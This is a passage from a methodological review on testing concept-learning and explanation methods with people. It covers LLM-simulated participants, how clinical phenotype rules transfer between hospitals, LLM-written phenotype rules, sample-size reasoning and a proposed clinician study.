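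This pattern limits how much work language models can save. If each person answers one question, researchers need about 80 people per method to detect a difference between true rates of 80% and 60%, and about 1,700 to detect one between 80% and 76%. These figures assume an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Language models would save the most money in the second case, but their ranking is also least reliable there.

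Running a language model more often makes its ranking more repeatable, but that ranking can still be the reverse of people's. With 100 responses, the language models recovered on average 93% of the pairwise orderings they produced with all their data, and with 300 they recovered 97%. The calculations also treat the human ranking as certain. In the teaching study, people scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations and 61.4% with causal ones, so another group might have reversed the order.

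### Feedback to a system that adapts

Most of these studies ask participants to respond to finished explanations. In concept learning, participants' answers also change what the program does next. Gröner and Chiou (2026) studied this kind of feedback in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, although their program learned a writing style instead of a concept.

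The program summarised Wikipedia articles, and participants edited each summary for a particular audience, such as young children watching television or busy managers. One algorithm used the participant's five latest edits as examples for the next summary. Another kept a written list of the participant's preferences. A third version, the baseline, learned nothing. The less a participant changed, the better the algorithm scored.

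GPT-4o first simulated the participant, editing 20 summaries in each run. Both learning algorithms beat the baseline after one edited summary but didn't improve after that. Gröner and Chiou then repeated the experiment with people, who edited ten summaries each. The algorithm that learned from examples showed no significant improvement between the first summary and the last. The algorithm with the list of preferences did improve, but everyone in that group had mostly deleted sentences, and the researchers didn't trust the result. They concluded that neither algorithm was worth its extra computation, the opposite of what the simulation had suggested.

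GPT-4o edited more thoroughly and consistently than people, which made its preferences easier to learn. Its edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 88 for people's. It tended to rewrite summaries that were already suitable, so the researchers had to ask it first whether any change was needed. People often made the smallest change that would do, so an unedited summary could mean either that the algorithm had done well or that the participant had made no effort.

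The human study is too weak to show that the algorithms are useless. Of the 64 people who finished, the researchers excluded 18 for taking less than five minutes and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. The remaining 30 were split into three groups of 8 to 13, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The exclusions also affected the preference-list group most, perhaps because its longer loading times had discouraged people. The simulation with GPT-4o could not have revealed such a problem because loading times did not affect the model's responses.

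The simulation also led the researchers to halve the number of summaries that people edited in the human study, because GPT-4o's results had stopped improving so early. If they stopped early because GPT-4o was unusually consistent, the algorithms may have needed more rounds to learn from people than the shorter study allowed.

### Explanations that help the judge more than the person

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared people and language models on a simulatability task. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, such as "Do all birds fly?", a language model's answer, and a changed version of the question, such as "Do some birds fly?". They predicted the model's answer to the changed question, first without and then with the model's own explanation. The participants were 28 student volunteers. Two other language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo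 and the stronger GPT-4.1, served as judges and did the same task.

With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Among the judges, accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1.

These gains aren't directly comparable, because the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. In one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted 57% of the questions without an explanation and 91% with one. Its overall accuracy rose 33 points, from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on attempted questions rose only 4 points, from 84% to 88%. If it had flipped a coin instead of declining, its overall gain would have been about 16 points. That is still far more than people gained, although the judges also answered many questions the volunteers never saw.

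On the questions that both had answered, the judge and the volunteers made the same prediction about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Explanations also helped the volunteers and the judge on different types of question. The volunteers gained most, 6 percentage points, when the new question included extra background facts. The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gained least on these questions when given explanations from the same model. The volunteers answered only about 100 questions of each type, so their gain represents about six answers, and the pattern needs to be replicated. But a researcher who used the judge to choose test questions might have dropped the ones most informative about people.

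None of the judges' scores would have shown the large increase in confidence. That increase matters because people who feel much surer but are barely more accurate may rely on a model when they shouldn't.

### Screening methods and drawing conclusions about people

The case for using language models to screen methods is mainly practical. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues propose using them to help refine a design before any clinician sees it, because clinicians have little time for studies. Kenny and colleagues suggest ranking candidate methods with language models and then testing the most promising with people. Gröner and Chiou also defend simulation as a cheap way to compare algorithms and prompts, despite their own results.

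Using language models in place of study participants works best for finding faults in the test itself. If a language model can do the task without the explanation, or if a list of class names beats every real method, the test is badly designed, and the researchers can fix it before recruiting anyone. These findings don't depend on the language model resembling people.

Screening out methods does depend on that resemblance. The human study will reveal when a language model has overrated a method, but a method it underrates never reaches that study, so nobody learns that it would have helped. Including one or two low-ranked methods in the human study would provide a check, as would keeping design decisions such as the number of rounds independent of the simulation.

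The case for treating language-model participants as evidence about people is much weaker. Kenny and colleagues' results make a large, consistent difference between methods in a simulated study somewhat more believable before a human study is run. They don't support conclusions about how accurate people will be, how confident they will feel or how much effort they will make. Those conclusions need human data from the same task, though statistical methods can combine that data with simulated answers. Hullman and colleagues have examined how to validate the simulated answers.

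In feature labelling, a language model could quickly judge whether each of Lage and Doshi-Velez's 989 hospital codes belongs to "anxiety". Comparing several language models and several wordings of the question might identify the borderline codes before a psychiatrist sees any. But how readily clinicians accept such codes varies from person to person, as it did among the people who labelled words for Raghavan and colleagues. Running one language model a hundred times shows how much its own answers vary, but as Kenny and colleagues note, that isn't evidence that it has reproduced the differences between people.

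## When results from one domain carry over to another

Lage and Doshi-Velez left open how well readable lists of features would capture people's concepts "in a variety of domains". Hospital researchers have the longest experience with this question, having spent years writing rules based on diagnosis and drug codes and checking them against patients' charts. Many of their rules need more than a list of codes, and the same rule can select quite different patients at different hospitals.

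### What changes between domains

People can judge some kinds of data, such as photographs, at a glance, so a user can scroll through the images that a definition picks out and notice when it is wrong. Lage and Doshi-Velez doubt that methods that rely on such inspection would work for data that nobody can take in so quickly, such as a patient's codes.

People also agree about some concepts more than others, and where they disagree, no single set of labels can match everyone's judgment. Bogani and colleagues, for example, agreed more often when labelling sparrows than emails. Medical training doesn't remove disagreement. *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* (2026), which classifies patients with Crohn's disease from their notes, cites agreement scores between human annotators from 0.54 to 0.98 for this kind of task.

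Whether results carry over also depends on users' expertise. Most people know which words in a review refer to the service, but few without medical training know what glyburide is for.

Finally, the concept may not fit the form of the rule, in which case even perfect answers can't produce a good definition.

### Concepts that fit the rule and concepts that don't

The concept "has received an antibiotic" fits the "at least one feature" rule perfectly, because one antibiotic on the record is enough and nothing else on the record can change that. The list of antibiotics is long, but feature labelling is meant for completing long lists.

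Treatment-resistant hypertension, which is roughly blood pressure that stays high despite several drugs, doesn't fit. Aldeia, Herman and La Cava (2025), in *Iterative Learning of Computable Phenotypes for Treatment Resistant Hypertension*, describe a rule that experts wrote for it. The rule includes patients who

- had high blood pressure at two or more outpatient visits while taking drugs from three different classes, or
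- had prescriptions for drugs from four or more classes.

The rule excludes anyone who had a heart failure diagnosis, a heart transplant or moderate to severe kidney disease before meeting one of these conditions. It contains a count, an exclusion and a time order.

Lage and Doshi-Velez's rule only checks whether the counts of the listed codes add up to at least 1. They describe this as a simplified version of a common clinical form, which compares the sum with a higher threshold. Restoring the higher threshold would be easy and would handle some counts, but the rule still couldn't distinguish three prescriptions for one drug from one prescription in each of three classes.

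No threshold can handle an exclusion, because adding a code can never switch the concept off. The rule would need a second list of codes that the patient must not have.

A rule that uses only these counts cannot account for the order of events. Suppose two patients both had high readings in March and May and both have prescriptions for three classes of drug. One started the drugs in January and the other in June. Only the first has resistant hypertension, but any such rule gives both patients the same answer because their counts are identical.

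Aldeia and colleagues' data include features that avoid this problem, such as the number of high readings while a patient was taking three drugs. These features make most of the definition a short rule again, but someone who already knew what the definition required had to build them.

Yes-or-no questions about single codes can't make up for a missing count or time order. For example, a clinician asked whether a blood-pressure drug belongs to "resistant hypertension" has no good answer, because yes would label every patient on the drug as having the condition, and no would leave out the treatment the concept depends on.

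Such concepts are common in medicine. *The eMERGE Network*, an early account of a large American research consortium, reports that investigators quickly found diagnosis codes alone weren't enough to classify patients for research. For example, a doctor may enter a code when ordering a test to rule out a disease. *PheValuator* (2019) compared several rules for each of several conditions, and the rule that required only one code had the highest sensitivity and the lowest positive predictive value. For systemic sclerosis, a rare connective tissue disease, one of the high-performing rules in *Rule-based and machine learning algorithms identify patients with systemic sclerosis accurately* requires the diagnosis code to appear at least four times.

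### How clinicians check a rule against charts

Researchers call a rule that finds patients with a condition in electronic records a computable phenotype. The eMERGE network has developed dozens of them since 2007 to link diseases to genes, and Pacheco, Rasmussen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing*, describe how it checks them:

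1. A lead hospital writes the rule, runs it on its records and draws a random sample of the patients it classified as having the condition. Often it also samples patients classified as not having it.
2. Clinicians or trained reviewers read each patient's entire record and decide whether the condition is present. If possible, two people review some of the same charts and a more senior colleague settles disagreements.
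3. The hospital compares these decisions with the rule's and revises the rule if necessary.
4. At least one other hospital repeats the check before the rest of the network uses the rule.

Unlike Lage and Doshi-Velez's simulated user, this procedure can provide a judgement of whole patients that doesn't come from the list of codes. It can therefore reveal a code that a clinician sincerely accepted but that brings in the wrong patients.

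In *Electronic Medical Records for Genetic Research*, Kho, Pacheco and colleagues (2011) report results for rules that identify five conditions, each checked on 100 charts at the hospital that developed it. The positive predictive value was 98% for both type 2 diabetes and cataracts, 97% for a measure of electrical conduction in the heart, 94% for peripheral arterial disease and 73% for dementia. The diabetes rule combined diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests, and excluded patients with codes for type 1 diabetes.

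Reviewers usually check only about 50 charts at the lead hospital and 25 at the second. If they confirm 23 of 25 patients, the estimate is 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 98%. With a sample this small, they could easily miss a serious drop in accuracy at the second hospital.

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because the patients a rule misses are scattered among thousands it didn't select. Pacheco and colleagues suggest sampling from patients who have at least one code for the condition, so that a reasonable share of the charts contain real cases. This saves reading time, but it leaves out patients whose condition was never coded, so sensitivity may look too high. Kho and colleagues were able to check two rules against groups of patients that researchers had recruited separately, and the rules found 71% and 90% of the cases.

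Even a careful reading of the chart can be wrong. Kho and colleagues warn that a missing diagnosis doesn't prove the patient is healthy, since another hospital may have provided the care.

### What happened when rules moved between hospitals

The diabetes rule carried over well. *Development and validation of a trans-ancestry polygenic risk score* reports that chart reviews at three eMERGE sites confirmed 98% of the patients with diabetes and 100% of those without it. The paper nevertheless dropped the exclusion for type 1 diabetes, which lowered sensitivity by removing anyone with even a single type 1 code. One stray code can wrongly exclude a patient under such a rule, just as it can wrongly include one when a single code is enough for inclusion.

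A less reassuring result came from comparing how hospitals had implemented the same written definition. Hripcsak (2019), in *Facilitating phenotype transfer using the OMOP common data model in eMERGE*, describes how the network's ten sites converted their records to a common format, so that they could all run one shared program. Five of them compared the patients it found with those their own earlier program had found. The measure of agreement was

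agreement = 2 × both / (2 × both + earlier only + shared only)

For type 2 diabetes, the results were (the letters are arbitrary):

| Site | Found by both | Earlier program only | Shared program only | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 0 | 4 | 95% |
| B | 1,179 | 95 | 30 | 95% |
| C | 3,139 | 819 | 1,588 | 72% |
| D | 735 | 1,165 | 18 | 55% |
| E | 242 | 381 | 250 | 43% |

For attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, a simpler definition, agreement ranged from 79% to 100% at the four sites with results.

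All sites started from the same description, code lists and flowchart, but one implemented a different algorithm, another counted only inpatient diagnoses, and a third added an exclusion that didn't belong. The shared program had mistakes too, and some differences arose because laboratory tests were missing from the converted records. Hripcsak attributes the disagreements more to data and databases than to the logic of the definitions. The comparison doesn't show which program was closer to the patients' charts, but at site E at least one must have been badly wrong.

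Pacheco and colleagues studied six definitions to which the network had added searches of clinical notes. At one hospital, the definition of atopic dermatitis missed many patients because much of the dermatology department's documentation was on paper. A definition for patients with both asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease did worse at the second hospital, possibly because its machine-learning component relied on how often certain features appeared. Elsewhere, a program counted the note "atrial fibrillation/flutter is no longer present" as a case. Such a definition could perform poorly even if a clinician had approved every term in it.

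Similar record systems seem to help results carry over. *Portability of a text mining algorithm for detecting adverse drug reactions* tested an unchanged algorithm at two Dutch hospitals that use the same record system. Sensitivity was 79% at one and 81% at the other, and positive predictive value was 54% and 53%.

The prevalence of a condition also varies between hospitals, and positive predictive value varies with it. In Hripcsak's comparison, the share of patients with type 2 diabetes ranged from 0.3% to 22.4% across sites. A rule with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity at every site would have a positive predictive value of 96% where the share was highest and 19% where it was lowest.

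In concept learning, the evidence needed depends on whether researchers want to reuse a finished definition or the method that produced it. A hospital with different coding habits could rerun the feature-labelling loop with its own clinicians, and their list might suit its records better than an imported one. But this requires evidence that the loop works with different clinicians and records, not only that one list of codes is accurate.

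### Rules written by language models

Writing and adapting these rules takes experts a long time, so researchers have begun to test whether language models can do it. The models seem better at sorting individual codes and drugs than at writing complete rules. *SHREC* (2025) draws this contrast and cites a test in which GPT-4o identified antibiotics in hospital records without error. If that result holds more widely, language models are already good at concepts that fit the "at least one" rule.

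In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations*, Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 the published documentation for five conditions and asked them to write programs to find patients with each condition. One definition of autoimmune disease required repeated diagnoses over time, but o3 wrote a program that accepted a single diagnosis or laboratory result. For type 2 diabetes, o3 merged several routes to a diagnosis into broad "or" conditions and dropped the visit counts and time limits. In both cases, o3 reduced a more complex definition to something close to Lage and Doshi-Velez's rule. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

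Two experts scored the 30 programs on seven criteria, such as logic and handling of time, and their scores agreed well. This kind of check can show whether a program follows the written definition, but not whether it finds the right patients. Yan and colleagues list testing at several sites and comparison with patient charts as future work.

Aldeia and colleagues used data on 1,200 patients from one health system in Pennsylvania, whom a physician had labelled by reading their charts. They had OpenAI models write rules for resistant hypertension and two simpler conditions. In the main version, a program ran each rule on the training patients and gave the model the rule's scores, along with up to ten patients the rule had wrongly included and up to ten it had missed. The model could revise the rule up to ten times, so it needed at most 200 labelled examples.

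They tested the rules for resistant hypertension on 300 other patients. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity. Guessing would score about 0.24, the share of these patients with the condition:

| | First attempt | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given only the condition's name and all features | 0.61 | 0.86 |
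| GPT-4o, given a definition and selected features | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Random forest | – | 0.90 |

Feedback about whole patients made up for the missing definition, although the confidence intervals for 0.86 and 0.79 overlap. The random forest scored higher, but with more than 5,000 nodes, it was too large to read as a rule.

A readable rule can still contain a strange condition. In one of the final rules, a diagnosis of low potassium together with a potassium prescription cuts the patient's score by more than half. Yet in the study's sample, 42% of patients with hypertension and low potassium had resistant hypertension, compared with 10% of everyone else. The condition may improve predictions once blood pressure and drugs are accounted for, but Aldeia and colleagues suspect it reflects how they sampled the training patients. If so, it could do harm at another hospital. They did not test whether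 clinicians would accept each line of the rule, or whether the rule works in another health system.

### Different preferences on different datasets

The form of model that suits people may also change with the data. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) used the time people took to work out a model's prediction to choose between models. The models were decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions about the case. The trees predicted whether mushrooms are edible in one dataset and whether people earn more than $50,000 a year in the other.

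The researchers first generated many trees that all predicted well. Participants then answered eight questions about one tree, and a program used their response times to choose the next tree, favouring those likely to be quick to use. After ten rounds, the search had arrived at different kinds of tree:

| Dataset | Participants per tree | What the search arrived at |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 9 | Fewest nodes and shortest paths |
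| Incomes | 7 | Fewest features |

Researchers often use measures such as path length in place of human judgement. A simulated user that preferred short paths would have been a reasonable substitute for the participants on the mushroom data but a poor one on the income data. The choice of measure matters because, in Lage and colleagues' simulations, the best model by one measure could rank very low by another.

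But the evidence from people is thin. All participants were machine-learning researchers, the differences were not statistically significant, and the search with people ran only once on each dataset, so its starting point may have influenced where it ended. A pilot on Mechanical Turk was too noisy to help. Workers averaged 31.6 seconds per question with one tree and 30.9 with another that had longer paths, and the variation between workers was much larger than this difference.

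### Why more participants can't replace more domains

With only two datasets, it is impossible to tell how much preferences usually vary between domains, and recruiting more people for the same two wouldn't help much. Suppose that researchers measure how much a method improves each participant's concept accuracy. The improvement for one person in one domain is then

average effect + domain's deviation + person's deviation

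Let t be the standard deviation of effects between domains and s the standard deviation between people in the same domain. With D domains and n people in each, the variance of the estimated average effect is

t²/D + s²/(Dn)

More people per domain reduce only the second term. Take t = 0.05 and s = 0.4, so that effects typically vary by 5 percentage points between domains and 40 between people. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is:

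| Domains | 700 people in total | 7,000 people in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.017 |

With two domains, recruiting ten times as many people barely improves the estimate, and no number of people could bring the standard error below 0.035. Spreading the original 700 people over ten domains reduces it to 0.022. If these values of t and s are realistic, Bogani and colleagues' studies of emails and birds, which had 705 people in two domains, have a standard error close to 0.038.

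The table also makes studies with few domains look more precise than they are, because it treats t as known. In practice, researchers have to estimate t from the differences between the domains they tested. A 95% confidence interval then extends about 5 percentage points either side of the estimate with ten domains, but 49 points with two, which is too wide to be useful.

Nobody has measured t for concept learning with people. In Lage and Doshi-Velez's simulations, the benefit of using the key's answers instead of approving everything differed by about 13 points between the restaurant and patient data, so 5 points is not an unreasonably high guess.

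Clinical rules give a rough idea of how much a single definition's accuracy can vary. A tutorial from OHDSI (2019), an international network for research with health records, reproduces a check of diagnosis codes for heart attacks. The positive predictive value was 86% overall but ranged from 76% to 94% across four organisations. Part of that range is due to chance. The confidence interval implies that about 140 charts were checked, and if each organisation contributed a quarter of them, chance alone would typically produce a range of 12 points. Removing the variation due to chance leaves a standard deviation of roughly 6 points between organisations.

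The formula also assumes that the tested domains are a random sample of the domains where researchers want to apply the result. Testing on ten collections of animal photographs would show how much effects vary between such collections, but it would reveal little about hospital records, where users can't judge a case at a glance and a concept may depend on the order of events.

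## A study that would test the feature-labelling method with people

None of the studies described so far compares concept definitions that people build by feature labelling with those they build by its main alternatives. Such an experiment is feasible and, with 36 people per method, could detect a gain of 10 percentage points in concept accuracy. But it would settle only part of the question, because "the method works with people" combines several claims that need different evidence.

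### Five claims and the evidence each needs

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The algorithm recovers a known list | A simulation with an oracle that reports sensitivity and how common each concept is |
| People can give the answers | Several intended users answer the questions, some of them twice, and researchers count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately |
| The definitions match the concept on new cases | Experts who haven't seen the definitions label new cases |
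| The method beats its alternatives in equal time | Researchers assign people to methods at random and give them the same time |
| The definitions help people use the model | People make decisions with the concept model, with only its answer, and without support |

Lage and Doshi-Velez support the first claim for two datasets, although they don't report how common the concepts are. The evidence on the second claim consists of one interview with a psychiatrist and several studies of people labelling words. The other three claims are still unresolved for definitions that people build this way.

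Each claim can be true even if the next is false. A clinician may consistently say that diabetes codes belong to "overweight", and the definition will still label thin patients as overweight. A definition may match experts' judgement but be no better than a list the clinician could have typed in the same ten minutes. Even the best definition may not improve anyone's decisions. In Bogani and colleagues' studies, people got most of the benefit of a concept model even when they saw only its answer.

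The fifth claim therefore needs its own experiment, which could reuse Bogani and colleagues' conditions once good definitions exist. One study could test the second, third and fourth claims together.

### The nearest existing experiment

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison for another purpose. They asked 37 people without programming experience, mostly students, to build filters for unwanted YouTube comments. Participants used three tools in random order, for 15 minutes each. With one tool they labelled comments as "keep" or "remove", with another they wrote rules based on words and phrases, and with the third they told a language model in plain English what to remove.

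Participants had first labelled 100 comments according to their own taste, and the researchers scored each filter against those labels. The software saved the filter every 30 seconds, so the researchers could measure how quickly each tool produced a usable result. Prompting the language model generally produced better filters sooner, mainly because those filters caught more of the unwanted comments. But participants struggled to refine their prompts, and performance often levelled off within five minutes.

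The rule-writing tool is similar to Lage and Doshi-Velez's definitions, since it removed any comment that matched at least one rule. Participants found the tool easiest to use when they had specific topics in mind, but preferred labelling examples when they knew what they disliked but couldn't define it. A clinician might likewise have a specific idea of "anxiety", or might recognise it without being able to define it.

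Two parts of the design would have to change for a hospital concept. The first is using the owner's labels as the standard, which is right for a personal filter because it only has to suit its owner, but colleagues will also rely on a definition of anxiety. The second is that participants saw the test comments before they built anything, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge might have influenced the filters.

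### The missing study

The study would randomly assign clinicians to three groups. The first would answer the program's yes-or-no questions about codes. The second would say whether a concept applies to whole patients, and the third would write the list by hand with a searchable catalogue of all the codes. This group would replace Lage and Doshi-Velez's simulation of manual work, which drew features at random from the answer key. A fourth group could edit a list drafted by a language model, since clinicians can now ask for one.

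All groups would work on the same concepts, and participants would choose their own starting codes. The program would record how many of these codes pass the check that Lage and Doshi-Velez applied to their seeds, instead of silently replacing those that fail.

Everyone would get the same time per concept, say ten minutes, instead of the same number of answers. The clock should keep running while the computer works. Wang and colleagues stopped it during these waits, which makes sense for comparing ways of expressing a preference but not for measuring a clinician's working time. If an answer takes 2.8 seconds, the average in Raghavan and colleagues' study, and the program needs two seconds to find the next code, ten minutes allow 125 answers, compared with 214 if the waits aren't counted.

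A fixed time limit can also be unfair to the second group, whose members will label only five patients per concept if a chart takes two minutes to read. They should get a well-designed summary of each record, as they would in any serious attempt to use the method. Saving every definition at short intervals, as Wang and colleagues did, would show whether the ranking depends on the chosen limit.

A separate panel of experts would label several hundred new charts to provide the standard for scoring the definitions. At least two experts would read each chart and decide whether the concept applies, without seeing any of the definitions, and another would settle disagreements. The standard error of a single definition's accuracy is about 4 percentage points with 100 charts and about 2 with 400. Plain accuracy could be the main outcome if about half the patients in the panel's charts have the concept.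 Otherwise, balanced accuracy is safer.

After the session, each participant would also label about 40 charts. If a participant's labels don't match their own definition, they probably accepted or rejected codes by mistake. If their labels match the definition but not the panel's labels, the experts disagree about the concept. Participants may label the charts to fit the list they have just made, but labelling the charts first would let the charts influence the list.

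### Why ratings and computed scores won't do

Asking clinicians how well the program understood them, or computing how closely their lists match an existing key, could give misleading results, though either would be easier. Two recent studies of explanations show how much such substitutes can mislead.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap indicated where to look. The researchers shifted the heatmap so that it overlapped the right stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, with about 50 people in each group. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more, where guessing would get half of them right:

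| Overlap with the right stretch | Predictions that were right | Participants who agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | – |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

The computed score falls by 15 points at every step, but people's performance doesn't follow the same pattern. The step from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference to their performance, and the result for the step from 100% to 85% was inconclusive. Even with a perfect heatmap, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right.

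Ratings did no better. People in the least accurate group predicted barely better than chance, yet more than a third of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. On average across the groups, none of the five ratings had a correlation with accuracy above 0.24. The ratings were somewhat more informative when the heatmap was fully correct, but in practice nobody knows in advance whether an explanation is fully correct.

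Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess tactics to people on Mechanical Turk. During practice, a program recommended moves. One group got no explanations, and another got empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third group learned something they could reuse, for example that the move "forks the king and rook with your pawn". All groups then solved test puzzles without help. The score for a puzzle was

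score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

The average was 0.129 with useful explanations, which is what someone gets for two moves in 30 seconds. With empty explanations it was 0.102, equivalent to two moves in 48 seconds, a significant difference (p = 0.024). But the groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or how much they thought the program explained, so a survey alone would have missed the difference in what people learned.

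The chess result is weaker than Baer and colleagues'. Useful explanations were not significantly better than no explanations, which scored 0.110. With only about 30 people in each group, finding no significant difference in satisfaction also doesn't prove that the groups were equally satisfied. The researchers dropped unfinished, slow and error-filled attempts, which left 208 of 371 test attempts and 70 of 97 people. If the explanations affected who finished, this filtering could have distorted the comparison.

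Neither study concerns concept definitions, so the point at which accuracy starts to matter may be quite different for them. But feature labelling seems especially likely to get good ratings it doesn't deserve, because the program proposes codes that resemble those the clinician has already accepted. Ratings would still be worth collecting to find out whether clinicians would use the tool again.

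### Predictions before the study and re-runs after it

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers would run the simulation on the same data, with the same concepts and time limit, and publish its predictions. The simulated user would answer from a list that other clinicians had written. The researchers would then score the simulated user's definitions against the panel's labels, as they would the participants' definitions, so that the two results can be compared.

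The prediction should include the size of the differences. For the original patient data, the simulation predicted that feature labelling would have an 18-point advantage over instance labelling. If the advantage with clinicians is 4 points, the simulation correctly predicted which method was better but greatly overestimated the benefit.

To find out why, the researchers could re-run the simulation, making the simulated user a little more like the participants each time. For this, each participant would need to answer the same questions after the session, covering the codes that the program is most likely to propose. Comparing the answers with the key would give each person's rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection. The two rates need to be estimated separately because a wrong acceptance usually does more damage. With 40 codes that aren't on the key, a wrong-acceptance rate of 20% has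 a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Source of the answers | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|
| Oracle, at the speed assumed in advance | 78% |
| Oracle, at participants' measured speed | 76% |
| Random errors at each participant's measured rates | 72% |
| Each participant's own answers, replayed | 66% |
| The real sessions | 65% |

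In this example, slower answers explain 2 of the 13 missing points, and the number of errors explains another 4. The largest loss, 6 points, appears when the simulation uses people's actual answers instead of random errors. So people's errors fall on codes where they do more harm than random errors would, perhaps common ones such as a glucose test. Rewording the question or showing how many patients a code adds might then help more than a faster program. The remaining point could come from fatigue or from answers that changed during the session.

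The order of the steps affects how much each one seems to explain, so the figures wouldn't be exact shares. They would still show where to look first, which a single comparison between the oracle and real people can't do.

### How many people the study needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of concept accuracy between people who use the same method, and Δ the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

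n = 2σ² · (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

With σ = 0.15 and Δ = 0.10, this gives 36 people per group, or 108 for three methods. Halving Δ to 0.05 quadruples the group size to 144.

Nobody has measured σ for feature labelling. In Baer and colleagues' study, it ranged from 0.125 in the group with the worst heatmap to 0.237 in the group with the best:

| Spread between people | Per group, for a gain of 0.10 | Per group, for a gain of 0.05 |
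|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.15 | 36 | 144 |
| 0.20 | 63 | 252 |
| 0.237 | 89 | 356 |

Some of the spread in Baer and colleagues' results was noise. With only 20 test curves, scores from pure guessing have a standard deviation of about 0.11, which accounts for most of the 0.125. A few hundred charts would reduce this noise. But luck can't explain the 0.237, which arose because some people worked out the rule and others didn't. Feature labelling could divide clinicians in the same way if only some of them understand that a single accepted code is enough to label a patient. A small pilot study would show whether 0.15 is realistic.

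Comparing feature labelling with two alternatives also increases the risk of a false positive. Tightening the significance level to 2.5% for each comparison to account for this raises the number of participants needed from 36 to 43 per group.

Clinicians are hard to recruit, so each one could use all three methods, as Wang and colleagues had their participants do. If a person's scores with two methods have a correlation of 0.5, a study with about 20 people in total could detect a gain of 0.10. Each person would have to work on a different concept with each method, because someone who has just judged 100 anxiety codes can easily write a list of them. The researchers would also need to vary which concept is paired with which method, so that an easy concept doesn't favour one method.

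If feature labelling and handwritten lists score about the same, a non-significant difference won't show that they are equally good. Baer and colleagues addressed this by choosing a margin of 10 points in advance and concluding that there was no meaningful difference only when their data ruled out a larger loss.

These numbers apply to one domain, and a general claim would require repeating the study in several.

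### A simulated user built from recorded behaviour

Researchers could also use recordings of real sessions to build a better simulated user for later experiments. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Q-OIL* for robots that learn while a person watches and takes over when necessary. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, in 24 training runs with about 200,000 recorded steps.

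One common kind of simulated supervisor takes over when the robot's current action is much worse than the best one available. In the recordings, however, the robot's actions were about equally good whether or not people intervened. People stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress. If V(t) measures how close the robot is to success at step t, the new simulated supervisor follows the rule

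probability of taking over = α if V(t) − V(t − k) < δ, and β otherwise

Here k is the number of steps over which progress is judged, and δ is the expected progress. The researchers chose the k and δ that best predicted when people took over, and set α and β from how often people did so.

People's corrections were also far from perfect. By the researchers' measure, the robot needed on average about three times as many steps to reach the goal after a person's action as after the best action, and 30% of the interventions moved it further from the goal. The simulated supervisor therefore gets its corrections from a half-trained controller that succeeds only 50% to 70% of the time.

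Teegavarapu and colleagues then ranked six learning algorithms by how well the robot performed after training. Four people supervised all six on two tasks, and the ranking was the same with the new simulated supervisor as with the people. Two other simulated supervisors, one that reacted to single bad actions and one that took over at random, produced different rankings, so researchers who relied on either could have picked the wrong algorithm.

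The new supervisor still predicted individual decisions poorly. On recordings set aside for testing, it found 61% of the moments when people were in control, but people were in control in only 17.5% of the moments it picked, about twice the 8.4% achieved by random choice. A simulated user can thus rank algorithms correctly without reproducing what any particular person does. But the human ranking came from only four people and two tasks, and could change in a larger study.

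For feature labelling, the equivalent would be a model that predicts which wrong codes people accept. It might give a higher probability of acceptance to codes that often accompany the concept or resemble one the person has just accepted. The researchers would fit the model to data from half of the participants and check whether it predicts each method's accuracy and the ranking of the methods for the other half. If it did, they could use it to compare new versions of the algorithm before testing with clinicians again.

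### Adding simulated answers to human ones

Simulated results can also make a human study more precise without replacing it. The technique is called prediction-powered inference. It uses a simulator to predict a score for every participant and for many additional people who never take part:

estimate = mean human score − λ · (mean simulated score for the participants − mean simulated score for the others)

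The number λ controls how much weight the simulator gets. The best value depends on how well the simulated scores track the human ones, and is zero if they don't track them at all.

Suppose that 100 clinicians have a mean concept accuracy of 66%, and a simulator predicts 74% for them and 76% for 5,000 others. The simulator overestimates the participants' accuracy by 8 points, but this error appears in both simulated means and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining 2-point difference suggests that the recruited clinicians are slightly worse at the task than the wider group. Setting λ = 0.5 adds half of this difference to the estimate, raising it from 66% to 67%.

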